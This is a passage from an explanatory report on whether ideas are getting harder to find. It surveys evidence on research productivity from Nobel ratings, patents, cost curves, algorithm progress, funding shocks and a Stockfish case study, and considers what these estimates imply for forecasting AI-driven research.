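Scientists can also judge the importance of discoveries without using citation records. In *Science is getting less bang for its buck*, Collison and Nielsen (2018) asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field and choose the more important one. Clancy gives an example in *Science is getting harder*: a physicist might have to choose between the Compton effect, which won a prize in 1927, and giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007. Collison and Nielsen then calculated how likely scientists were to prefer a discovery from each decade to one from another decade.

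Physicists gave their highest ratings to discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, the period of the quantum revolution, and the ratings mostly decline for discoveries made after that. In chemistry and in medicine, discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century were rated higher than those from the first half. *Science is getting harder* finds no clear trend within the second half in either field.

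Ratings of prizewinning discoveries can be a sign of diminishing returns even if they stay flat over time. The Nobel committees choose only a few discoveries each year, however many scientists there are. If each scientist's chance of a major discovery had stayed the same as the profession grew much larger, there would have been more major discoveries to choose from, and the best few each year should have become more impressive. In chemistry and medicine, the scientists surveyed did not rate later discoveries as more impressive.

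The survey can't measure the size of this effect. If 60% of physicists prefer one discovery to another, the preferred one could be slightly more important or a hundred times more. Hindsight may also favour older work. Physicists learn quantum mechanics as students and use it throughout their careers, while a discovery from the 1980s has had less time to prove useful. But hindsight should also favour older discoveries in chemistry and medicine, where the first half of the century did worse.

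The comparison stops at the end of the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won prizes when Collison and Nielsen wrote. They regard this shortage as a bad sign in itself. Clancy reports that before the 1970s, about 90% of awards went to work published in the previous twenty years, but by 2015 the share was closer to 50%. The astrophysicist Martin Rees draws the opposite conclusion from the growing delay in physics, according to National Geographic (2014). Because the number of prizes is fixed, the wait will also grow if more discoveries deserve one, so the delay alone cannot show whether great discoveries have become scarcer or are waiting in a longer queue.

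### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the idea production function) proposes that one cause of diminishing returns is the growing amount researchers must learn before they can add to earlier discoveries. As knowledge accumulates, they can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for discovery, or they can learn a smaller part of the field and depend on colleagues for the rest. Jones calls this the burden of knowledge.

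The invention of the microprocessor illustrates the second response. Ted Hoff had the original idea and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world able to do it.

To test the idea, Jones used records of American patents, including 2.1 million from 1975 to 1999 that name the inventors. He found the ages of about 55,000 of these inventors on a public website of birth dates. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it increased in all 36 technological categories he examined. Among people who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35, the age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. Jones measured specialisation by how often solo inventors changed fields between consecutive patents, and found that they did so less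 over time.

Jones also compared fields at the same point in time. He measured the knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge worked in larger teams and were more specialised, but they were no older at their first invention. His explanation is that people avoid a field that demands much longer training unless it also pays more, so training times become similar across fields. People in the more demanding fields learn a narrower part of the subject instead.

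The most successful researchers have also been starting later. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did their noted work rose by six years over the twentieth century. These researchers did not make up for the lost time by being more productive later in life.

In the model Jones builds on these facts, the burden of knowledge affects growth in much the same way as a shortage of easy ideas. It raises β, because each discovery adds to what the next generation must learn. The crowding that Chu and Evans describe affects λ instead.

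The measured changes are too small to explain most of the decline in research productivity. If inventors work on as many patents as before but in larger teams, the rise in team size lowers the number of patents per inventor by about a quarter over 24 years, or a little over 1% a year. In the national data of Bloom and his co-authors, research productivity fell by about 5% a year. Losing six productive years from a forty-year career would reduce an inventor's output by another 15%, but that reduction would be spread over a century. If the burden of knowledge explains most of the decline, it must do so mainly by narrowing what each researcher knows, and that effect is much harder to measure.

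### Would the burden of knowledge limit AI systems?

An AI system would avoid at least part of this burden, because developers can copy a trained system with everything it has learned, while universities must train every new scientist from the beginning. A single system can also combine knowledge from more specialties than any human researcher could master. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, suggests that this ability may be an essential advantage of AI, and points to tools that already identify new materials and ways of making chemicals that people would struggle to find.

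If a forecast takes its β from the history of human research, part of that β may come from the limits of human learning and part from a shortage of easy ideas. AI systems could reduce the first part but not the second. The historical data cannot separate the two because both grow as knowledge accumulates. A β estimated from human researchers may therefore be too high for AI systems, by an amount that nobody has measured.

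Broad knowledge would not remove the other constraints on research. Jones models research as a set of tasks in which the slow ones hold back the rest. If a project consists of two tasks that take the same time, and a machine makes one of them instantaneous, the project takes half as long, and improving that machine further will not help. In one version of the model, unlimited machine ability makes progress at most four times as fast if machines replace people on a quarter of the tasks that people now do, and up to 225 times as fast if they replace people on 90%. These are initial gains for a given research budget, and they would shrink over time if ideas kept getting harder to find.

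Jones therefore expects much larger gains in pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, than in drug development, which depends on experiments. The strength of the bottlenecks in this version matches estimates from a study of human teams in hundreds of fields. It is uncertain whether the same value holds when machines do part of the work.

AI could make crowding worse. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that tools that help individual scientists write more papers may slow science as a whole by adding to the excess of publications and spreading poor software practices. Hao and colleagues (2026), cited in The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system*, report that AI tools increase the impact of individual scientists but narrow the focus of science.

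A reader of *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a repost of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, objected that the essay is about the language models of July 2025, while the predictions it disputes are about much more capable future systems. This difference matters for crowding, which Chu and Evans attribute partly to readers having too little time to judge each new paper on its merits. An AI system that could read and assess every paper in a field would not have to rely on the famous ones.

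## How unevenly technologies improve and how advances pass between fields

Unlike citations and prizes, cost and performance figures measure something close to the A in the idea production function, and researchers have collected them for dozens of technologies. Forecasting AI as "a typical technology" requires choosing a comparison group from such a collection, and the choice greatly affects the forecast. Over ten years, a technology improving by 10% a year becomes about 2.6 times as good, while one improving by 100% a year becomes about 1,000 times as good.

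### Cost curves

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six rules for predicting the cost of a technology, using data on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and memory chips, over periods of 10 to 39 years. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which dates from 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles.

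Nagy and his co-authors tested the rules by hindcasting, which means they fitted each rule to the data up to some past year and compared its predictions with what happened later. Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but made large errors on later data, a sign that it had too many parameters.

The two laws perform similarly because production in most of these industries grew roughly exponentially. Suppose production grows by 20% a year while cost falls by 10% a year, both as continuous rates. Cost then falls by about 29% with every doubling of production, so a forecaster can predict it from either the date or the level of production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws also usually err in the same direction. We therefore can't tell from the data whether costs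 fall because time passes or because people make more of the product. Smooth growth makes the effects of λ and β hard to separate for much the same reason.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a simpler model on a similar collection. Each year, the logarithm of cost changes by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. If the forecaster estimates the average change from m years of data, the expected squared error τ years ahead is roughly proportional to

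τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the accumulating shocks, and the second from errors in estimating the trend. With five years of data, the sum is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for a forecast twenty years ahead, so the typical error (the square root of the sum) grows about ninefold. With sixteen years of data, the typical error at twenty years is a third smaller. Farmer and Lafond made about 6,400 hindcasts, and the errors grew much as the formula predicts, but they were larger than expected throughout because good years tend to follow good years. Allowing for this roughly doubled the expected squared error.

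Rates of improvement vary widely between technologies. The average yearly fall in cost was about 57% for DNA sequencing, 39% for transistors, 10% for solar panels, 6% for polystyrene and 2% for milk. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies but dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, among them crude oil, American corn and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. After inflation, coal costs about as much as it did in 1890. Their results therefore describe how predictable progress is in technologies that are already improving, and a comparison group drawn from the remaining 53 leaves out technologies that did not clearly improve.

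Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Farmer and Lafond estimate that the typical size of a yearly shock is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the improvement rate, both on a logarithmic scale. If the shocks are independent, after ten years they would typically move the cost of a technology improving by 50% a year a factor of 3.5 above or below its trend. For a technology improving by 5% a year, the factor is only about 1.2. A forecaster who compares AI with the fastest-improving technologies should therefore expect rapid progress and allow for large errors.

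These curves show little sign of a general slowdown. Beyond about eleven years, costs in Farmer and Lafond's data fell slightly more slowly than predicted, but few of the records are long enough to test this. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a comparison in which the costs of six energy technologies fell faster than either experts or trend models had predicted. Steady cost curves are still compatible with diminishing returns because they don't measure research effort. Transistor counts also rose at a steady rate while the industry's research effort multiplied.

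Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast suggests a way to rely less on the choice of comparison group. They estimated the rate of improvement from 33 years of solar prices alone and used other technologies mainly to judge how large the errors might be. They concluded that solar panels would probably keep getting about 10% cheaper each year, with a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013. A forecaster with good historical data on AI progress could likewise estimate the trend from that data and the error margins from other technologies.

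### Improvement rates across the patent system

Most technologies have no such price record. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) used patents to estimate how fast technologies improve. They sorted about five million American patents into 1,757 domains, each a group of inventions that serve the same function and draw on the same body of knowledge. They measured how central each domain's patents are in the citation network. A patent is central if many citation paths between older and newer patents run through it. Among 30 technologies with measured performance, those with more central patents had improved faster, and Singh and his co-authors used this relationship to estimate rates for all domains.

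| Domain | Estimated improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Network management for client-server applications | 228.8% |
| Data management for online commerce | 178.1% |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% |
| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5% |
| Mechanical devices for hair removal and wrinkles | 1.9% |

Technology domains improve by an average of 19% a year, but a few very fast ones raise that figure. More than 60% improve by less than 12.5% a year, so the typical rate is nearer 12%. Only 201 domains improve faster than the 36.5% that Singh and colleagues give for integrated circuits, and over half of these are in computing and communications. The twenty fastest all involve software. A forecaster who compared AI with software would start from a rate roughly ten times that of the typical technology.

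The software figures are also the least certain. Researchers have rarely measured the performance of software over long periods, so these estimates depend on a relationship found mostly in other kinds of technology. Singh and colleagues note that their estimated rates for software systems exceed the measured rates for many algorithms.

The number of patents in a domain, used here as a rough measure of research effort, explains only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates. Effort could still matter, because on a steady path the growth rate of output depends on how fast effort grows. A large field whose effort grows slowly can therefore improve more slowly than a small one whose effort grows quickly. The method also adjusts centrality for the size of each patent's official class, which may hide part of any real effect.

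A high improvement rate is not evidence of a high r, because r also depends on how fast research effort grows. A field whose output and research effort both grow by 100% a year has an r of 1, while a field that improves by 12% a year with effort growing by 3% has an r of 4. To predict what happens when effort changes, a forecaster needs a comparison group of fields with similar r, and the patent estimates cannot be used to identify one.

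### Progress in algorithms

Algorithms are a closer comparison for AI software than physical technologies are, and their rates of improvement vary just as widely. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, examined chess and Go programs, physics simulations, the factoring of large numbers, two kinds of logic and optimisation problem, and some forms of machine learning. Better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware, and the gains were fairly smooth from year to year.

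Six domains are a small sample, and at least one of them, mixed integer programming, attracted attention because it had improved so much. AI Impacts, a research group that summarised the findings, notes that progress in other optimisation problems was less consistent. It also describes steeply diminishing gains in machine learning's percentage accuracy. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gains measured this way must eventually shrink even if the methods keep getting better. The evidence ends in 2013, and progress in machine learning sped up soon afterwards.

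For a more representative sample, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They identified 113 families of algorithms, each made up of methods for solving the same problem exactly, and counted an improvement only when a new algorithm changed how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. For example, a simple sorting method needs about n² steps to sort n items, while a better one needs about n log n, which makes it about 100 times as fast for a thousand items and about 50,000 times as fast for a million.

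The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the size of the problem:

| Items in the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Nearly half of the algorithm families barely improved at any problem size, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone found an algorithm whose number of steps didn't grow exponentially. Sherry and Thompson also checked whether newer algorithms take extra steps that this measure ignores, and found almost none in the 65% of families where they could reconstruct the number of steps. Fast matrix multiplication is an exception, since some of its theoretically best methods are too cumbersome to use.

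Progress on some algorithms has come in rare, large jumps. Finding the best arrangement of a binary search tree, a structure for looking up data, originally took a number of steps that grew exponentially with the number of items, n. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to about n³, and in the same year Hu and Tucker reduced it to about n log n, which no exact method has since beaten. A forecast that extrapolated from the 1971 gains would have greatly overestimated later progress. Averaged over several decades, however, the same history looks like rapid yearly progress.

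Sherry and Thompson found that the discovery of better algorithms has slowed. In the 1970s, computer scientists improved 34% of known algorithm families and started 23 new ones, and both figures fell in later decades. The easier ideas may have run out, or researchers may have moved to approximate methods, which the study excludes. Some algorithms had also reached a proven mathematical limit. The idea production function with a constant β has no such limit, so in that model more effort always brings further progress, however slowly.

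Grace's smooth curves are compatible with the sudden jumps in Sherry and Thompson's data because the two measure different things. A chess program gets better through many small changes, none of which Sherry and Thompson would count as an improvement. AI software probably resembles the chess program more than the textbook algorithms, since engineers judge it by its performance and do not expect an exact solution. Still, the textbook algorithms are a reason not to assume that every part of a software field will keep improving.

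The algorithms Grace studied improved about as fast as hardware, which is odd because different people worked on each. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that programmers may always have plenty of ideas but need faster computers to try them out. If so, some of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from research on chips.

### Advances that come from other fields

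Economists call it a spillover when research in one field causes progress in another. In *Innovation Network* (2016), Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr looked for spillovers in patent citations. If chemistry patents often cite work in materials science, for example, materials science is "upstream" of chemistry. They mapped these links for 1975 to 1994 using 1.8 million American patents. A field tended to produce more patents after 1995 if patenting had grown in the fields upstream of it.

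Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, extended the test to nearly ten million patents in about 650 fields. They found that patenting grows faster in a field when the fields it cites are growing faster. This correlation has strengthened over the decades, and it disappeared when they rewired the citation links at random. They then fitted a model to data up to 2002 and used it to predict patenting from 2003 to 2017. On average, its errors were about 20 percentage points smaller than those of forecasts based on each field's own history. The model was more accurate in 63% of fields but significantly less accurate in 18%. When they gave it the actual later growth of the neighbouring fields, the average reduction in error rose to 28 points.

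These results do not prove that one field's discoveries cause another's, because a boom in demand or a change in patent law could raise patenting in several related fields at once. *Evolution and structure of technological systems* (2018) used counts of Swedish innovations from 1970 to 2013 instead of patents, and found that industries responded to both their suppliers' innovations and their customers' needs. Singh and colleagues also suggest that technologies with central patents improve faster partly because they benefit more from advances elsewhere.

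The model of Pichler and colleagues adds other fields' knowledge to the idea production function. On a steady path it gives:

growth of a field = [λ × growth of its own effort + s × (1 − w) × growth of its source fields] / (1 − s × w)

Here s measures how strongly new discoveries depend on existing knowledge from all fields, and w is the share of that knowledge that comes from the field itself. If w = 1, the field is isolated and the formula reduces to the earlier one, with β = 1 − s.

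Pichler and colleagues estimate s at between 0.85 and 0.94. For an isolated field, that would mean a β of about 0.1, whereas Bloom and his co-authors found a β of more than 3 for the American economy. But Pichler and colleagues count patents, while Bloom and his co-authors measure productivity, and a doubling of patents need not double productivity. Shared booms may also have raised Pichler and colleagues' estimate of s.

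### How spillovers distort estimates of r

An example from Pichler and colleagues shows the effect of counting only a field's own researchers. Two fields each have λ = 0.5 and s = 0.5, and each draws half of its knowledge from the other. In isolation, each would have an r of exactly 1. The last two rows of the table follow from Pichler and colleagues' formula.

| | Field 1 | Field 2 |
|---|---|---|
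| Growth of research effort | 2% | 5% |
| Growth of output if the fields were isolated | 2% | 5% |
| Growth of output with spillovers | 2.75% | 4.25% |
| r, counting only the field's own effort | 1.38 | 0.85 |
| Growth of output if Field 1 stops expanding its effort | 1.25% | 3.75% |

The analyst would conclude that returns to effort are high in Field 1 and low in Field 2, although the two fields differ only in how fast they hire. The estimated returns are too high for a field whose sources are advancing faster than it is, and too low for a field that is ahead of its sources.

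The last row matters for forecasts. Field 1's growth would fade towards zero if the field were isolated, but here it settles at 1.25% a year because Field 2 keeps supplying new knowledge. Field 2 slows down even though nothing has changed within the field itself.

Counting the research in every contributing field also causes problems, which is why Bloom and his co-authors left out the price of light. If they had counted only the people who design lamps, they would have credited those designers with better generators and the semiconductor research behind LEDs. But most research on generators has other purposes, so including all of it would overstate the effort devoted to light. Erdil and colleagues point out that the choice between a narrow and a broad measure matters most in young fields, where the narrow measure often grows much faster because it starts from so little. Faster growth in measured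 effort lowers the estimate of r.

Progress in chips also makes it hard to measure the returns to AI software research. Researchers need computing power to test new training methods, and Erdil and colleagues list growth in this computing power among the inputs that a count of software researchers leaves out. If computing power for experiments has grown faster than the number of researchers, dividing software progress by the growth in researchers attributes to them progress that the chips made possible. The resulting r then overstates what additional researchers could achieve by themselves.

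Such an estimate can still give good forecasts while researchers and computing power keep growing in the same proportion as before. It becomes misleading when one grows without the other, for example if a chip shortage holds back experiments while laboratories keep hiring, or if AI systems greatly increase research labour but must share the existing chips.

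## What happens when funding or researcher numbers suddenly change

When research effort and output both rise for decades, the trends can't show how much progress less effort would have produced. Progress may also increase effort, because promising fields attract funding. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Gleevec, a successful leukaemia drug that grew out of research on cell signalling. Its success may have led both governments and firms to spend more on that subject. Patents would then have increased along with public funding even if the public money had achieved nothing.

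Economists therefore look for changes in effort caused by something unrelated to a field's prospects, such as a war or a quirk in the funding rules. If effort jumps while knowledge stays the same, the response of output mainly reflects λ, the exponent on current effort. It reveals much less about β, because ideas become noticeably harder to find only after output has risen substantially, and few studies follow a field for that long.

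### Chance grants in medical research

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), an American government agency, is the world's largest funder of research. Panels of scientists each rank the grant applications on one topic. Each NIH institute, which usually covers one group of diseases, then combines the rankings from many panels and funds applications in order until its budget runs out. Near the cutoff, an application's success depends partly on how the rankings happen to combine, so two research areas with equally good applications can receive different amounts of funding.

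Azoulay and his co-authors looked at the 25 applications on either side of each cutoff. If an area had ten applications in this group, they expected five to succeed, and they counted any money beyond that as a windfall. An area's windfalls in one year did not predict its funding in the year before or after, which suggests they were due to luck.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.7 more patents by private firms. The average area received about $41 million and had about 25 related patents, so a quarter more funding led to about 11% more patents, an elasticity of 0.44. This is an estimate of λ if patents measure the flow of new ideas and NIH funding measures research effort.

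The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range from just below zero to about 0.9, so the data do not quite rule out that the money had no effect. Without the windfall method, the same data give an elasticity of 0.59. Some of the difference may arise because promising areas attract more money, but Azoulay and colleagues suggest another reason. Scientists can move into an area when they expect its funding to grow, whereas a windfall only pays for applications they have already written. The response to a planned increase may therefore be larger.

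Patents also take a long time to appear. Only 20% of the grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 had produced research relevant to a patent within ten years. About half of the patents resulting from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so evaluating each disease separately would have missed them.

### How private spending responds to public spending

The NIH funds only part of medical research, and firms may change their own spending in response. They might spend less because the government is already doing the work, or more because public research makes new products possible.

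In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) used predicted changes in defence research to isolate the effect of government funding on privately funded research. Military budgets depend largely on politics and security, so they are less likely than other research budgets to follow commercial promise. The data covered industries in many rich countries and individual firms in France. When government-funded research rose by 10%, privately funded research rose by 5% to 6%. Firms in the same industry in other countries also spent more on research, and the additional private research raised productivity.

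When firms respond to government funding by spending more on research themselves, public money looks more productive than research effort is. Suppose the government pays for a fifth of an industry's research and firms pay for the rest. A 10% increase in government funding directly raises total effort by only 2%, but the total increase reaches 6% to 7% once firms raise their own spending. An analyst who compared the extra output with the government's contribution alone would overestimate λ about threefold.

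The same issue affects the NIH estimate. The original λ of 0.44 treats NIH money as the whole research effort, but in 2008 the NIH paid for 28% of American medical research and firms paid for about 59%. If these shares apply to each research area and firms do not respond, 10% more NIH money raises total effort by 2.8%, and a 4.4% rise in patents implies a λ of about 1.6. If firms respond as strongly as they did to defence research, total effort rises by about 6%, and λ is about 0.7. All three values come from the same experiment, but 1.6 and 0.7 also depend on assumptions about shares and firms' responses that may not hold in medicine.

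### Research contracts in the Second World War

The largest sudden change in American research funding came between 1940 and 1945. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 2,200 contracts with firms and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, for work on radar, penicillin and other wartime needs. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share.

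*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) compares patenting from 1930 to 1970 in local clusters, each consisting of one technology in one county. Before the war, patenting followed similar trends in clusters that later received a lot of money from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) and clusters that received little. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters produced 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters without OSRD patents. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, electronics patenting in 1960 was ten times its pre-war level.

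A cluster with twice the wartime share of OSRD patents had 20% more patenting in 1960 and 30% more in 1970. If effort had returned to normal after the war, the idea production function with a positive β would predict a gradually shrinking gap, because a temporary burst of effort gives a field only a temporary head start. But effort did not return to normal. New firms moved in or started up, and most of the later patents came from organisations that had held no OSRD contracts. The gap cannot be used to estimate β, because part of it reflects the people and money that arrived after the war.

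Without the wartime programme, some of these inventors would probably have worked elsewhere. Gross and Sampat found that patenting declined after the war in clusters with little OSRD funding, which suggests that some invention simply moved. The local figures would then overstate the national gain. But the United States pulled ahead of other countries in the technologies that OSRD had funded, so relocation within the country is unlikely to explain all of the local gains.

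The money also worked only where there was already a research community. The whole effect came from the 5% of counties with the most patents in the 1930s. In a separate paper, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat warn of limits to generalising from the wartime effort to other settings.

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

A sudden increase in researchers can have a very different effect from an increase in funding. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States, which already had about 29,400 active mathematicians. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) uses publication records to measure the effect.

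The newcomers were only about 1% of the total, but from 1992 to 2008 they published an average of 27 papers each, compared with about 7 for the Americans. They were also concentrated in certain fields, because decades of isolation had led Soviet mathematicians to specialise in subjects such as differential equations, while Americans worked more on statistics. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans whose work overlapped with that of Soviet mathematicians to those whose work did not.

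Some Americans gained from the new ideas. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he found that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such questions. But on average, competition outweighed this benefit. Borjas and Doran estimate that an American whose research fully overlapped with Soviet work published about 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years than one whose research was unrelated to it, or about a third of the average output.

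They then compared the total number of papers with forecasts of what American mathematicians would have published if the émigrés had not come.

| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast without the émigrés | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Published by Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Published by émigrés | 371 | 433 |
| Actual total | 9,245 | 7,831 |

The actual total does not differ significantly from the forecast in either period. In the first, the Americans published so much less than forecast that the émigrés' papers cannot all have been a net addition to the total. In the second, the Americans' shortfall is too small to distinguish from chance, so the longer-run figures are consistent with both no gain and a gain equal to the émigrés' entire output.

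Even the first period doesn't show that λ is zero, because Borjas and Doran measured the effect of adding researchers while most of what they need stayed the same. Between the academic years 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in US PhD-granting mathematics departments rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and it fell in the leading departments. When a department hired a Soviet mathematician, an American often had to find work elsewhere or stop publishing. Journal space and readers' attention were limited too.

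### Why extra money and extra people give different answers

Extra money can cause the opposite problem, a shortage of trained people to hire. The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that higher wages absorb part of the money governments spend on research. If a budget rises by 10% and researchers' pay rises by 4%, the budget pays for only about 6% more researchers. If output then rises by 3%, the elasticity is 0.3 when we measure effort by money and 0.5 when we measure it by people. Erdil and colleagues note that this problem matters more in fields that already spend heavily, such as the chip industry.

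Dividing spending by wages solves this only if the wages are those of the researchers concerned. If a funding boom raises only the pay of chip engineers, the average graduate income that Bloom and his co-authors used hardly changes, and the higher salaries still count as extra research effort. The problem should be worst just after a sudden increase in funding. A slow increase gives students time to train for the new jobs, so a response measured over two or three years may understate what the same money could achieve over twenty.

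Money can also buy equipment. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) give researchers and capital, such as laboratory equipment, separate exponents in the idea production function. Capital equipment and software account for about 4% of direct research spending in American academia, but about 15% in physics. For a field that spends a fifth of its budget on capital, their model is consistent with exponents of 0.4 for researchers and 0.1 for capital. Doubling the number of researchers then multiplies the flow of new ideas by 1.32, doubling the equipment multiplies it by 1.07, and doubling both multiplies it by 1.41. Adding researchers without equipment therefore gives a lower λ than adding both.

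### Regression estimates of λ and β

The exponent of 0.4 for research labour comes from a larger set of studies in which economists fit the idea production function to data from many countries, industries or years. Besiroglu and colleagues surveyed these estimates and chose consistent values of 0.4 for research labour and 0.5 for the existing stock of ideas. Their equation gives the absolute gain in ideas, so the second exponent corresponds to 1 − β. In the notation for percentage growth, λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, which gives an r of 0.8.

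Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many separate studies, point in a similar direction. According to Erdil and colleagues' summary, Neves and Sequeira (2018) found weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, which suggests a small positive β, and their 2020 study found fairly strong diminishing returns to current effort, which suggests a λ well below 1.

An r of 0.8 is hard to reconcile with data from the American economy, where Bloom and his co-authors found an r of about 0.29. Research effort there grew by 4.3% a year, so if r were 0.8, productivity should have grown by about 3.4% a year on a steady path, more than twice the actual rate.

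Many of the regressions measure output by patents rather than productivity, which may explain part of this gap. Poor measures of effort can also lower the estimate of λ. Some economists measure effort by patents, so if a change in the law doubles the number of patents while inventors work as before, effort appears to have doubled with no effect on output. Separating λ from β is also as hard with regressions on long national trends as it is from the trends themselves. A meta-analysis can average out errors that differ between studies, but not errors that most of them share.

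These estimates are better evidence that λ is below 1 than that β is small. The effects of windfall grants and of crowding in mathematics departments give independent reasons to expect diminishing returns to current effort (λ below 1), but no sudden change in funding provides similar support for a small β.

### From small changes to a thousandfold increase

Some questions about AI involve far larger increases in research effort than any of these studies observed. The table shows how the growth rate of output would initially respond if λ were the same at every scale.

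| λ | Growth rate after 10% more effort | Growth rate after 1,000 times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9% higher | 4 times as high |
| 0.4 | 3.9% higher | 16 times as high |
| 0.7 | 6.9% higher | 126 times as high |
| 1 | 10% higher | 1,000 times as high |

The first three values all lie within the 95% range of the NIH estimate. Forecasts based on them differ by only a few percentage points for a small grant increase, but by a factor of about 30 for a thousandfold increase. Even a much more precise study of small changes would leave a wide range of forecasts.

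We also have little reason to expect λ to stay constant. A research area that suddenly gets more money can hire scientists from other areas and share existing laboratories and journals, but a thousandfold increase would soon exhaust these. Some research must also wait for earlier results, however many people are available. If laboratories, equipment and jobs expanded along with the number of researchers, crowding might be milder than it was among the mathematicians. The wartime programme is the closest precedent for such a coordinated expansion, but it was far smaller than a thousandfold increase.

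Even an exact value of λ would tell us only the initial jump in growth. If effort rises a thousandfold and then stays constant, growth falls back to its former rate once output has multiplied by 1,000^r. With λ = 0.4, growth is 16 times as fast at first, whatever the value of β. Before growth returns to its former rate, output multiplies by about 250 if r is 0.8, but by only about 7 if r is 0.29.

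## Estimates of returns to research effort in software and AI

Economists have decades of data on both output and research effort for chips, corn and the American economy. For AI software, they often have only an average rate of progress and a count of the people who published in the field. Tamay Besiroglu wrote a 2020 thesis on research productivity in machine learning. In 2024, Erdil and colleagues, including Besiroglu, compared four methods of estimating r and applied them to a chess program and four other kinds of software. Whether r is above or below 1 matters more for AI software than for other fields, because it may one day do its own research.

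### Four methods of estimation

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of effort, but this gives r only if the field has reached its steady path. Near that path, the gap between the field's growth rate and its steady growth rate shrinks at a rate of λ times the growth rate of effort. The estimate is therefore least reliable when λ is small or effort grows slowly.

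Linear regression uses the whole record. Taking logarithms of the idea production function turns it into a sum:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β × log A + λ × log I

An ordinary regression can then estimate λ and β from many closely spaced observations. But the logarithm of growth is defined only when growth is positive, so the method fails if the data include even one year of zero or negative growth. Erdil and colleagues did not use regression on American productivity because it fell between 1976 and 1983. Regression also cannot separate λ from β when output and effort rise together.

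Maximum likelihood estimation adds random shocks to the equation and finds the values of λ, β and θ that make the observed record most probable. It can handle bad years and sudden jumps, and Erdil and his co-authors recommend it where data are plentiful. But the analyst has to assume a form for the shocks. For example, one shock might affect all the research done at a given moment, or each piece of research might have its own. Erdil and his co-authors found that this choice alone changes the estimates substantially. For the American economy, the method gave an r of about 0.25, but the uncertainty in λ was so large that they could not rule out zero.

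These two methods need at least four data points, because the equation has three unknown constants and the shocks add a fourth. Bayesian inference can work with a single data point. The analyst starts with a range of plausible values for each constant, called a prior, and narrows it using whatever data exist. With so little data, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can check whether the equation describes the field.

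### The chess program Stockfish

Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers estimate the gain in playing strength from each update. Erdil and colleagues converted its ratings from 2013 to 2024 into efficiency, treating about 99 rating points as a doubling, which gave them 255 observations. They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the main platform for testing proposed changes to the program.

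In 2020 the developers added a small neural network for judging positions, and efficiency jumped. A jump this large would be almost impossible if the shocks followed a bell curve, so a fit that assumed a bell curve could give misleading values of λ and β. Erdil and his co-authors therefore used a model that allows rare, large improvements.

Their best fit to the chess data has λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which gives r = 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. This λ is close to the 0.4 that Besiroglu and others chose from earlier regressions and to the 0.44 from windfall NIH grants. The chess data show a clearer link between effort and progress than the American productivity data. If effort had no influence, a link at least this strong would appear only about 0.4% of the time.

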